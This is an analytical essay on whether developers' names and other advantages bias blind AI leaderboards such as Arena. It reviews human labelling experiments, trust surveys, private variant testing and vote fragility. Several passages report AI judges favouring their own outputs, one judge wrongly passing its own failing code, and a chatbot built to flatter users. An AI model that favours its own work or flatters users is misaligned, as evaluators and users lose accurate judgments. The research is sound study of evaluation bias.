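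Some participants saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw the labels the wrong way round.

| Labels | Share choosing GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|
| Correct | 47.8% |
| None | 55.3% |
| Swapped | 61.5% |

Haverals and Martin report the bias as 13.7 percentage points, the difference between the top and bottom rows. This counts the label's effect twice, because swapping the labels takes the human label from one passage and gives it to the other. The difference is 0.56 in log-odds, so having the human label when the other passage has the AI label adds half of that, or 0.28. If the two passages were equally good, the one labelled human would get 57% of the votes.

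Prejudice against AI can't help one AI developer against another. Arena voters know that AI models wrote both answers, so any such prejudice counts equally against both. One label in the experiment named GPT-4, but no one saw the same passage credited to Claude or Gemini.

Some of the 0.28 may come from fame, because the human label named Queneau, a celebrated author. When Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with labels that said only "human" or "AI", the bias was about as large, but all the raters in those repeats were AI models, so we don't know how much Queneau's name mattered to people.

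Another experiment suggests that a human label raises trust, rather than an AI label lowering it. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people rated identical comments under different labels. Average trust was 3.69 for comments attributed to a human, 2.93 for those attributed to an AI, and 2.83 for those with no label. The unlabelled comments may have scored low because people distrust anonymous comments or assumed that an AI wrote them.

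The text itself can affect trust more than its label does. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) swapped labels on health information and found average trust of 3.80 for text labelled as coming from health professionals and 3.67 for text labelled as AI. Regardless of label, AI-written text scored about 3.85 and human-written text 3.62, a gap nearly twice as large as the one between labels. These averages conflict with the paper's suggestion that labels may influence trust even more than the actual source does.

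Even blunt warnings have modest effects. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a personal dilemma with a chatbot designed to flatter them. A label that only identified the chatbot as an AI made no detectable difference, and the most severe warning lowered people's ratings of the chatbot's answers by only 0.14 standard deviations. People seem to have based their ratings mostly on the long conversation they had with the chatbot.

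### Which developers people trust

Surveys give some indication of which real developers people favour, which experiments with invented companies can't show. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026 and asked them to rank the providers they trusted most.

| Assistant | Have heard of it | Used it in the past month | In the top three for trust, among non-users who know it |
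|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99% | 86% | 54% |
| Gemini | 96% | 77% | 60% |
| Claude | 79% | 34% | 41% |

Among Claude's users, 76% put it in their top three, 35 percentage points more than among non-users. For ChatGPT, the difference was 24 points. Zou concludes that trust comes from use rather than reputation.

The survey can't establish that, as Zou acknowledges, because people who already trust an assistant are more likely to start using it. Reputation also seems to affect the rankings. The average respondent knew about six assistants, so if people ranked those six at random, each would reach the top three half the time. Non-users of ChatGPT and of Gemini presumably gave some of those places to assistants they did use, but they still put the one they didn't use in the top three more often than chance would predict. However, the survey included few non-users of ChatGPT, and some of them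 probably avoid it for a reason.

The most relevant result for the third premise, that names favour well-known developers, comes from people who ranked both assistants in a pair. They put Claude above ChatGPT by 59% to 41%, and above Gemini by 66% to 34%, although Claude is the least known of the three. Arena's voters are more likely than most people to have used several assistants. If they recognise Claude and ChatGPT, their votes may favour Claude, the less famous name.

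People can trust a provider without having a high opinion of its answers. Zou's questions about trust were mainly about handling personal information responsibly, and a company can be good at that and bad at answering questions, or the reverse. The survey also provides little evidence about small developers. Fewer than half of the respondents had heard of DeepSeek, and an unfamiliar name can't change a vote much, except by sounding obscure.

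### The likely size of a name effect

The table converts each result into the chance that a rating from the favoured group is higher than one from the other group, so that the experiments can be compared. Where a study reports standard deviations, the conversion assumes that ratings follow a bell curve.

| Experiment | What differed | What people judged | Chance of winning | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
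| Morabito and colleagues | Better or worse model described | Intelligence, before use | 68% | 0.75 |
| Morabito and colleagues | Better or worse model described | Usefulness and ease, before use | 62% | 0.49 |
| Klesel and Messer | Five or three stars, chosen by the user | Quality, after use | 63% | 0.55 |
| Liu and colleagues | American or Chinese company | Honesty and care, before use | 57% | 0.29 |
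| Liu and colleagues | American or Chinese company | Competence, before use | 50% | 0 |
| Haverals and Martin | Human or AI label | Match to a style | 57% | 0.28 |
| *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* | Human or AI label | Trust in the text | 56% | 0.23 |
| *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* | No label or severe warning | Quality, after use | 54% | 0.16 |

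The effects were largest when people gave ratings after reading explicit scores but before seeing any output, and in an experiment where people chose their own model. When researchers assigned the labels at random and people had outputs to judge, the effects were about 0.15 to 0.3.

A developer's name is a weaker signal than most of these labels, because raters don't learn from it that a model is bad or that a machine wrote text a person could have written. A reasonable guess is that a famous name adds between 0.1 and 0.3 to the log-odds of being preferred over a model with an unknown name. If every voter recognised the famous developer and none recognised the other, that would add 17 to 52 Elo points. Between two famous developers, the effect is probably close to zero on average and could favour either.

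These figures are rough. Most of the experiments compared ratings from different people, and some people rate more generously than others. This adds noise that is absent when one voter compares two answers, so the same change of opinion could decide more votes than the table suggests. But the effect could also be smaller, because participants knew what the label said, while a voter in a blind comparison can only guess the developer.

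### When a famous name counts against a developer

High expectations can hurt a famous developer if its answer disappoints. In Morabito and colleagues' experiment, the more the page had oversold a model, the further its ratings fell once people used it. But the oversold models still ended up ahead, so disappointment seems to reduce the benefit of a good name without reversing it. Disappointment might do more damage when a voter notices an obvious mistake in an answer they believe came from a leading laboratory.

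A negative effect more likely comes from dislike of the company or its country. Some voters may mark down an answer because they think it came from a company whose politics, owner or data handling they object to, and the best-known companies attract the most such objections.

Opposite prejudices can also cancel out in an average. Suppose a developer's name adds 0.2 to the log-odds for half of the voters who recognise it and subtracts 0.2 for the other half. The average effect is about zero, although the name influenced all of them. A leaderboard with voters from many countries could therefore look unbiased even if its Chinese-language votes favoured Chinese developers and its English votes favoured American ones.

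## Whether developers' names change AI judges' ratings

Researchers have tested AI judges by swapping the developers' names on outputs, but they haven't yet run this test with people. A developer's name can change an AI judge's rating of the same text, but different judges favour different names, and fame alone doesn't reliably raise ratings. Many AI judges also prefer their own model's outputs when the names are hidden, and in the larger experiments this preference affects ratings more than the names do.

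### Swapping names on blog posts and files

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a blog post of about 200 words for each of ten titles. Each model then judged all 30 posts, choosing the best of the three for each title and scoring every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. They did this once with no names, once with true names and twice with false names, so that each model's posts appeared once under each of the three names.

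The table gives the share of votes that each judge gave to its own posts.

| Judge | No names | True names | False names |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50% | 45% | 26% as "Gemini" |
| Claude | 47% | 60% | 54% as "ChatGPT", 18% as "Gemini" |
| Gemini | 45% | 11% | 51% as "Claude" |

Posts received fewer votes from all three judges, including Gemini, when they appeared under Gemini's name, and more votes when they appeared under Claude's. The Gemini judge gave more than half its votes to the posts under Claude's name, whichever model had written them, including 61% when ChatGPT had. Differences in writing quality can't explain this, because each model's posts appeared under Claude's name in turn.

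With the first set of false names, the Gemini judge preferred posts labelled "Claude", and the Claude judge preferred posts labelled "ChatGPT". These votes don't support the paper's conclusion that judges in that round consistently favoured the posts they believed were their own.

Ten titles are a small sample, and the paper reports no significance tests. The judges apparently voted on each title many times, since the paper gives percentages such as 11.32%, but repeated votes on the same posts don't show whether other posts would give the same result. The scores also changed much less than the votes, by at most 12 points out of 100.

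Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, ran a much larger name swap on newer models and found smaller effects. Popov wrote four documents, gave them file names such as "Document_from_Claude", and asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to mark the writing quality out of ten. Each model marked every document 152 times under each of six file names, for a total of 10,944 marks. On average, Argon gave documents 0.05 points more under its own family's name than under rivals' names, while Sol gave them 0.04 points less and Sonnet 0.10 less.

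These averages are small, but the effect of the name varied widely between documents. Sonnet marked a sample exam answer 0.75 points higher under Claude's name than under its rivals' names, but marked a book extract 0.56 points lower. A strong preference for a name in an experiment with few texts may therefore disappear with other texts.

The name's effect may also depend on how the judge receives it. In a small side test, Claude's name raised a Claude judge's mark for the exam answer from about 3.6 to 4.3 when the file name was part of the prompt. When a Claude judge opened an uploaded file, the name lowered the mark from about 4.8 to 4.5.

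### Answer Rank Bias

A judge may prefer its own model's answers because they are better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* deals with this by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. Its main measure, Answer Rank Bias, takes the average rank that outside judges give an answer and subtracts the rank given by the judge from the model that wrote it:

Answer Rank Bias = average rank from outside judges − rank from the answer's own judge

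Rank 1 is the best, so a positive result means the judge favours its own answer. Suppose three outside judges rank an answer 4th, 5th and 6th out of eight, for an average of 5, and its own judge ranks it 3rd. The bias is 5 − 3 = 2 positions.

The study used eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family. The models answered 620 questions that US physicians had asked while treating patients. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the names hidden and the order shuffled. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26), and all eight favoured their own answers.

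The researchers then repeated the ranking for 200 of the questions with each model's name on its answer. The last column of the table shows the change in bias on those questions. The average ranks are derived from the study's published results.

| Model | Average rank from the other seven judges | Average rank from its own judge | Answer Rank Bias, names hidden | Change with names shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
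| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.94 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | +2.22 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | +1.24 | −0.12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.97 | −0.11 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | +0.73 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | +0.68 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | +0.65 | −0.08 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.32 | −0.06 |

A judge with a low favouritism figure isn't always fair. The other judges already ranked Claude Opus 5's answers about second, so Claude Opus 5 could raise its own answers by only one position, and it nearly always did. The smaller Qwen model slightly favoured its own answers but still ranked them near the bottom, so counting how often it chose itself would have missed the favouritism.

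Showing developers' names reduced the average bias by 0.094 positions (95% confidence interval 0.040 to 0.148), or about 8%. After a correction for testing eight judges, only the reduction for Claude Opus 5 was statistically significant.

In a list of eight, moving up one position means beating one more of seven rivals. A bias of 1.22 positions therefore adds about 17 percentage points to an answer's win rate. An average answer's win rate would rise from 50% to 67%, or about 126 Elo points if the answer's own judge cast every vote. Showing the names would reduce that gain by only about 10 Elo points.

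The study has no physician ratings yet, so some judges may have been right about strengths in their own answers that the others missed. The size of the bias also depends on the task, and it was only 0.53 to 0.62 positions in 200 simulated patient consultations.

Answer Rank Bias also can't detect a preference that all the judges share. If a famous name moved the answer in the first example up one place in every ranking, the outside judges would put it 3rd, 4th and 5th, and its own judge would put it 2nd. The bias would still be 4 − 2 = 2. The experiment therefore measures how names affect self-preference, but not whether a famous name helps an answer overall.

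### Judging choices instead of writing

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the test. They asked ten models to pick 20 ingredients for a single story from a list of 200 one-sentence options, such as events and characters. Each model did this 30 times. The models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities. The models hadn't written any of the sentences, but their choices were distinctive enough for a simple program to identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

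Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score, but some of those selections scored well with nearly every judge. After adjusting for the quality of each selection and the strictness of each judge, Chae and colleagues found a self-preference of 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06) when they excluded two judges that gave almost every selection the same scores. A judge that gives everything a 6 can appear to favour its own weak selections because other judges score them lower.

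An analysis that kept all ten judges also found no significant self-preference on average, but large differences between judges. Some may have favoured their own selections while others marked theirs down.

In the second experiment, the researchers told judges that a selection was "your own selection" or came from "another language model", sometimes falsely. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher with the "own" label, whoever had made it. Six judges scored selections labelled "own" higher than unlabelled ones, and scored those labelled as another model's lower. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for the other label.

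The labels also affected judgments of longer texts. On 90 research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points out of ten but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. Neither label named a developer, so these experiments show a bias towards work labelled as the judge's own rather than towards famous developers.

### Why names strengthen the bias in some studies and weaken it in others

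In the medical study, names slightly weakened self-preference. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* that names strengthened judges' existing tendencies. Five models explained which types of business pose the greatest payment risks, then scored one another's explanations out of ten, once with the models' names and once with labels such as "Expert 1".

| Judge | Score for its own work compared with the other judges' average, names shown | Names hidden |
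|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.77 | +0.56 |
| Grok 4 | +0.71 | +0.60 |
| Perplexity Sonar | +0.21 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.31 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.1 | −0.33 | −0.30 |

Hiding the names reduced these differences by 26% on average but didn't reverse any of them. However, each model wrote only one set of explanations. The judges were also prompted to run ten samples and calculate the averages themselves, so the ten scores behind each average may not be independent.

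GPT-5.1 gave its own explanations almost the same score as 26 payments experts did on average. Its self-rating looks low only compared with the other AI judges' ratings.

One reason the results conflict is that a real name carries a reputation, while "your own selection" doesn't. A judge biased toward itself but against the name "Gemini" could raise its score for output labeled "your own selection" and lower it for output labeled "Gemini". The name swap on blog posts fits this explanation, since true names increased Claude's preference for its own posts and nearly eliminated Gemini's.

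A judge also has to be able to identify itself correctly. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash which version of Claude they were, and both answered Claude 2.0. The researchers used the developers' programming interfaces, which leave out the instructions that give a public chatbot its name.

Lehr and colleagues asked models to match their own name or a rival's with good and bad words. On the public ChatGPT website, GPT-4o made 90–98% of its matches in its own favour. Through the programming interface, the share was only 51–53%, about what chance would produce. When the researchers added a line telling the model it was ChatGPT, the share rose to 91–94%. Researchers usually run AI judges through this kind of interface, so a judge that sees its own name on an answer may not connect the name with itself.

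Answer Rank Bias can also change because the outside judges' rankings change. If Claude's name leads outside judges to rank Claude's answers higher, Claude's bias falls even if Claude, as a judge, ranks them the same as before. Or a judge that sees its own name may adjust its rankings to offset favouritism. The average bias alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

In the larger studies, names affect ratings less than the self-preference that judges show when names are hidden. In a second experiment, Popov had three models write 90 texts and collected 25,920 marks. When the texts carried no name, Sol marked its own family's work 0.34 points higher than expected and Argon marked its own family's 0.55 points higher, while Sonnet marked its own family's 0.28 points lower. Putting the family's own name on these texts, instead of a rival's, raised the marks Argon gave by 0.16 points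 and those Sol gave by 0.02, but had no clear effect on Sonnet's.

Even 0.16 points could decide a close comparison. In the first experiment, nearly all of Argon's repeated marks for the same document were within about half a point of their average. With that much random variation, a text given an extra 0.16 points would outscore an equally good one about two-thirds of the time.

### Recognition or shared taste

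AI judges can often name the developer of a text when asked, but they may prefer their own outputs without recognising them. A model presumably writes in the way it was trained to treat as good, so it may also rate similar writing highly. This preference would bias a leaderboard, but it wouldn't be leakage, because it doesn't require any belief about who wrote the text.

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to separate the two explanations. Five models answered questions about long passages, gave reasons for their answers, and then judged pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. When a judge's own answer was wrong, the judge was more likely to prefer it if it could identify that answer as its own (a correlation of 0.63).

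The researchers then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Judges recognised their own answers less often and became less likely to prefer them when those answers were wrong. The same edits had much less effect when a judge compared two other models' answers, so a loss of quality doesn't explain the change.

This result suggests that recognition matters, but predictability could also explain it. An AI model's own writing is usually predictable to it. A judge might rate predictable text higher without inferring who wrote it, and a few unexpected synonyms would reduce that advantage too.

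Mahbub and Feng next had each judge rewrite its rival's answer in the judge's own style. The bias grew, though it should have disappeared if style were its only cause, and the judges became better at identifying their own answers. With the styles matched, they seemed to choose the answer they agreed with. This also weakens the correlation as evidence that judges recognize their own answers, because a judge that doesn't know which answer it wrote can guess that it wrote the one it agrees with.

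A final test put style and agreement in conflict by pairing each model's answer with the other model's reasons. The three stronger judges were more likely to choose the rival's correct answer when it came with reasons they had written. Both the style and the content of an answer can therefore produce self-preference.

Even when a judge only has to check facts, some of the bias could come from the judge making the same mistakes as the model it is judging. A model that misunderstands a task when writing a program may misunderstand it again when judging the result. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether computer programs would pass particular tests, then ran the programs to check. When a program failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to say it had passed if GPT-5 had written it as it was if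 an unrelated model had. Overall, 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct.

Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference was related to a judge's ability to identify its own outputs. But *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research in which judges favoured other models that behaved like them, which a judge can do without recognising itself.

Judges in the medical study were told not to work out which model had written each answer, but they still favoured their own by 1.22 positions. They may still have recognised a style, but self-preference doesn't seem to depend on deliberately identifying the author.

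Chae and colleagues' results with story ingredients are harder to explain by taste alone. Each model chose the ingredients it considered most useful, so if it judged by the same taste, it should have preferred its own selections. On average, the models didn't. Chae and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that judges favour what is familiar. However, the ingredients were sentences from a fixed list, so they lacked the familiar wording that might normally cause the preference.

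### Favouring oneself and favouring the famous

Self-preference helps a famous developer only when the judge comes from that developer. This may happen often, since *The Judge Is Not Impartial* notes that OpenAI's models are the most common judges in medical AI testing. Prestige would also lead judges from other developers to favour the famous name. *BiasScope* (2026) lists favouring well-known model names as a known bias of AI judges and compares it to a brand effect.

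Lehr and colleagues could separate a judge's preference for itself from a preference for a prestigious developer by changing which model they told the judge it was. They asked GPT-4o to rate the safety of a hospital chatbot out of 7. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated the chatbot 0.15 points safer if GPT powered it than if Gemini did. When told it was Gemini, it rated the Gemini-powered version 0.55 points safer.

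If GPT-4o had only favoured itself, the two gaps would have been the same size. Their average, 0.35 points, estimates its preference for whichever model it identified as. The remaining 0.20 points is a preference for Gemini that doesn't depend on that identity. The same calculation for Gemini 2.0 Flash gives a 0.19-point preference for GPT. With self-preference removed, each judge slightly favoured the other's name, so they had no shared preference for one name.

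A judge can even favour a name with no reputation. When Lehr and colleagues told models that they were Kingo, a fictional AI model, the models associated Kingo with good words. Fame may have mattered more for chief executives' names. Both models associated Google's Sundar Pichai with good words more than they did OpenAI's Sam Altman, whichever model they believed they were. Lehr and colleagues attribute this to how well known each executive is, but people may also write more kindly about some executives than others.

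Three AI code reviewers also differed in how they responded to the names of AI models. Each reviewer decided whether to accept a piece of code or test it first. The code stayed the same, but its stated author varied among models from 12 families. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was more cautious whenever it saw a model's name, with the smallest increase in caution for OpenAI's models and the largest for Google's Gemma models. It was even more cautious when the stated author was "an external assistant", which has no reputation. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B accepted code more readily under any Claude name than under any name from its own family.

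Each reviewer had a stable order of preference, but the three orders differed. If the reviewers had learned a common ranking of prestige, the orders should have matched. Translating the instructions also changed the results. An invented author's name made the Qwen reviewer more likely to accept code when the instructions were in English, but less likely when they were in Polish. The experiment used only 63 pieces of code, each in a working and a faulty version, and the reviewers were small models with step-by-step reasoning turned off. More capable judges might agree more closely.

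Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, had seven judges score three models' answers to 58 questions, with the names hidden and then shown. No judge scored its own answers, which ruled out self-preference. Of the 36 comparisons in the main results, three were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. The direction of the effects is also unclear, because the paper defines the gap as the hidden-name score minus the named score but describes positive gaps as gains from showing the name.

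A source's nationality can also affect AI judges. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) found that four models, including China's DeepSeek, agreed less with the same statements when they were attributed to "a person from China".

AI judges that favoured a rival's name didn't always favour the best-known one. Claude's name gained the most votes in the blog-post experiment and the most trust from the Qwen code reviewer, although fewer people have heard of Claude than of ChatGPT or Gemini. AI judges may have learned each model's reputation among programmers and other frequent users, which can differ from its fame among the public. If so, showing AI judges the names could favour a well-regarded smaller developer over a larger one.

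## Other advantages large developers have on blind leaderboards

A well-known developer can score higher in a blind vote even when voters have no idea who made the answers. For example, it can test many versions of a model and publish only the best, or use the requests it collects to learn what Arena's users ask for. Such gains aren't leakage, because they don't depend on anyone's beliefs about the developer, but the scores alone don't show whether a gain came from leakage or from these other advantages.

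Most of the evidence comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which combines records of about two million Arena battles and covers 243 models from 42 developers. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard. Arena published a reply disputing several of the paper's claims.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels. Between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models, Singh and colleagues found 27 of these private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard, but none from academic laboratories. The conference version of their paper, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reports that Meta then made one model public, which ranked second.

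The researchers asked each anonymous model who had made it. Some of the answers may have been wrong, but Arena didn't dispute the counts in its reply.

Publishing only the best of several scores inflates the result even if the variants are identical. Suppose a developer submits the same model five times under different labels, and its true score is 1500. Random variation in the votes produces scores of 1492, 1497, 1500, 1503 and 1508. The developer publishes only the 1508, which is eight points above the true score.

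The more variants the developer tests, the more luck is likely to raise the best one's score. The table shows the average gain for identical variants if each score has a margin of error of 13 points, as the first-place model's score did in late 2026. The last column assumes that Arena then collects as many new votes for the published variant as it already had and combines them with the old ones.

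| Identical variants tested | Average gain when the best is chosen | Gain left after an equal number of new votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 15 | 7 |

Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena by submitting one of Cohere's models twice without saying that the copies were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores weren't meaningfully different. That is correct, but a developer who can choose between two scores still benefits from random differences like this one.

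The researchers also submitted two different variants of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1059 and 1097. That gap is harder to attribute to chance and probably partly reflects a real difference in how much voters liked the two variants.

The main dispute is over the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated a developer choosing among variants and reported inconsistent gains, about 100 points from 10 variants in their summary but about 50 points from 20 in their main text. Arena objected that the gain depended entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. In Arena's own simulation, which started from real Arena data, testing 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes added about 11 points, close to the 15 in the table.

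Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes luck from real differences between variants. The effect of luck on a score shrinks as new votes come in. If one variant really is better, its higher score is accurate, and Arena considers helping developers find their best model part of a leaderboard's purpose.

Luck alone can't produce a gain of 100 points, as Arena says, but even 11 points is more than the difference between thirteenth and twentieth place. Developers who can test many variants also benefit from real differences between them. A developer with 27 variants can release the one that best suits Arena's voters, and may overtake a developer whose models are better on average but who tested only one. The winning model's score is accurate for Arena, but the model may not be the developer's best for other purposes.

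Singh and colleagues accused Arena of offering private testing to a few preferred developers under an unstated policy. Arena answered that it had published the policy in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for. It said it had tested nine unreleased models (including vision models) for Cohere since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Even if the rules are the same for everyone, they favour developers who can afford to train many variants.

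### Unequal shares of battles and data

Arena doesn't show every model equally often. In early 2025, the most-shown models from Google and OpenAI each appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with 22% for xAI's, 18% for Meta's and 3% for models from Reka, a small company. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data from Arena's battles and Google 19.2%. All 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%.

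Arena replied that open models' share is 40.9% and that the researchers' figure of 8.8% left out open-weight models such as Llama. The two accounts are compatible, because *The Leaderboard Illusion* lists 8.9% for 41 fully open-source models separately from 29.7% for open-weight ones, for a total of 38.6%. But large developers also make open models, such as Meta's Llama.

Arena also confirmed that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience. The extra battles mainly make a model's score more precise. They don't raise it directly, because they add losses as well as wins.

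Large developers also benefit indirectly from the data they get through Arena. A developer that runs its own model for Arena sees every request users send to the model, while a developer whose model runs on another company's servers could ask for only 20% of the data from its battles. Old requests are useful because users repeat some of them. Of the requests Cohere received from Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

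Singh and colleagues tested how much such data could help by training three versions of a small model on different mixtures of Arena data and other material. They then used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
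|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a gain equivalent to about 200 Elo points, while general knowledge didn't improve. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result isn't evidence of a gain on Arena itself. ArenaHard's rankings match Arena's closely, with a correlation of 98.6%, but that correlation is across different models and doesn't show that people would favor a model trained this way as much as GPT-4o did. The experiment makes it plausible that Arena data helps a developer, but it can't show how much the data helped Google or OpenAI.

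### Unequal removal of models

Arena also stops showing some models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost disappeared from battles, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. This affected 80% of proprietary models, 88% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones.

A retired model keeps its score from older requests, even if it would do better on newer ones. The share of requests in Russian, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that was especially good at Russian but retired in 2023 would have had little chance to benefit from this increase.

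Removing one model can also change the order of the others. Singh and colleagues simulated four models whose strengths depended on the task. When one dropped out halfway through and the mix of tasks then changed, the final ranking was different. But which models gained depended on the win rates chosen for the simulation, so it shows that removals make rankings less reliable but doesn't show that they systematically favour large developers. The difference between 80% and 89% is also much smaller than the differences in battles and data.

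### What Arena has changed since 2025

Arena still lets developers test several variants of an unreleased model and gives them the results privately. A developer can withdraw a variant before the test ends. Singh and colleagues had recommended that Arena publish every variant's score and limit the number of variants each developer could test, perhaps to three at a time. Arena does neither under its current policy, although it says that the system's capacity limits testing.

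Arena has added safeguards for the models that developers do release. Since September 2025, it has marked a model's score as preliminary if the model was privately tested before release, and it removes the mark once enough new votes come in. If a model joins the leaderboard through early access, its developer must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. If the two versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

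In July 2025, Arena changed its calculation to give less weight to battles between models that appear often. It says this keeps scores unbiased however often it shows each model. The weighting can correct for unequal numbers of votes, but it can't undo what a developer has learned from extra data or supply new votes for a retired model. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models. Under its policy, public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, with adjustments for the accuracy of the leaderboard and for users' experience. In April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still cited more frequent battles for new and leading models as an example.

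Outsiders can also check more of Arena's work. According to its blog, Arena released its ranking software in December 2025 and the full history of its leaderboards in April 2026.

Arena has built a business selling evaluations to AI developers and other companies. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that Arena's annualised revenue had reached $30 million by December 2025 and had more than tripled since. When it launched the service, Arena, then called LMArena, promised to evaluate every model by the same method, with no preferential treatment. There is no known evidence that customers get higher public scores, but a richer developer can buy more feedback from the people whose votes decide the ranking.

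### How few votes can decide first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change which model came first. Testing every combination would take too long, so they used an approximation to find the most influential votes. They then removed those votes and recalculated all the scores to confirm that the leader had changed.

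| Source of the votes | Who judged | Votes removed to change the leader | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

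The two decisive votes on Chatbot Arena were losses by one version of GPT-4 to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing those votes moved it from second place to first. A loss to a much weaker opponent lowers a model's Bradley–Terry score more than a loss to an equal. MIT News' *Study* (2026) quotes Tamara Broderick, the senior researcher, as saying that voters behind such results may have clicked the wrong button, not paid attention or been unsure which answer was better.

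This is a worst case, because the researchers chose the most damaging votes. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The two models were also nearly tied, and OpenAI had made both, so the change didn't affect which developer came first. MT-bench was more stable, perhaps because experts judged answers to carefully designed questions, but it also compared only six models.

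Even without private testing, the model in first place has probably been lucky. Sorting models by score selects for luck as well as ability (*SOTA or Luck?*, 2026). *The Leaderboard Lottery* (2026) estimated that, depending on which of six benchmark tasks was used, the apparent winner would truly be the best between 0% and 58% of the time. A simulation of Chatbot Arena showed similar instability.

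Since November 2025, Arena has shown the range of ranks each model could hold, given the margins of error, and it treats models with overlapping ranges as tied. These ranges account for random error but not leakage.

Even a small amount of leakage can change the order of close competitors. In late 2026, 49 points separated first and twentieth place, an average of about 2.6 points between neighbours. To close a gap of that size, a famous developer would need extra leakage of only 0.015 in log-odds. With a name effect of 0.30, it would gain that much if voters recognised it in 5% of votes and never recognised its rival. This would change about four in every thousand votes between equally good models, or around 12 of the leader's 3,309 votes.

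Those 12 votes could be ordinary ones, because they would all shift the score in the same direction. New votes would gradually correct a lucky score from private testing, but they would also bring new leakage. So if a famous developer's lead shrinks after release, it looks more like luck, while a lasting lead could come from leakage, better models or training on Arena data.

### Exposure on Arena and the visibility of papers

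A widely read preprint helps a scientist because reviewers who have seen it know who wrote it. Frequent battles on Arena do not help a developer in this way, because a voter who sees a model for the first time learns nothing from how often other people have seen it.

The inequality is also much larger on Arena. At ICML, reviewers were only slightly more likely to have seen preprints from top institutions, whereas Google's and OpenAI's most-shown models appeared about ten times as often as Reka's. Private testing also has no close equivalent in peer review. A scientist can send a rejected paper to another journal, but can't submit 27 versions to the same journal and publish only the one reviewers liked best.

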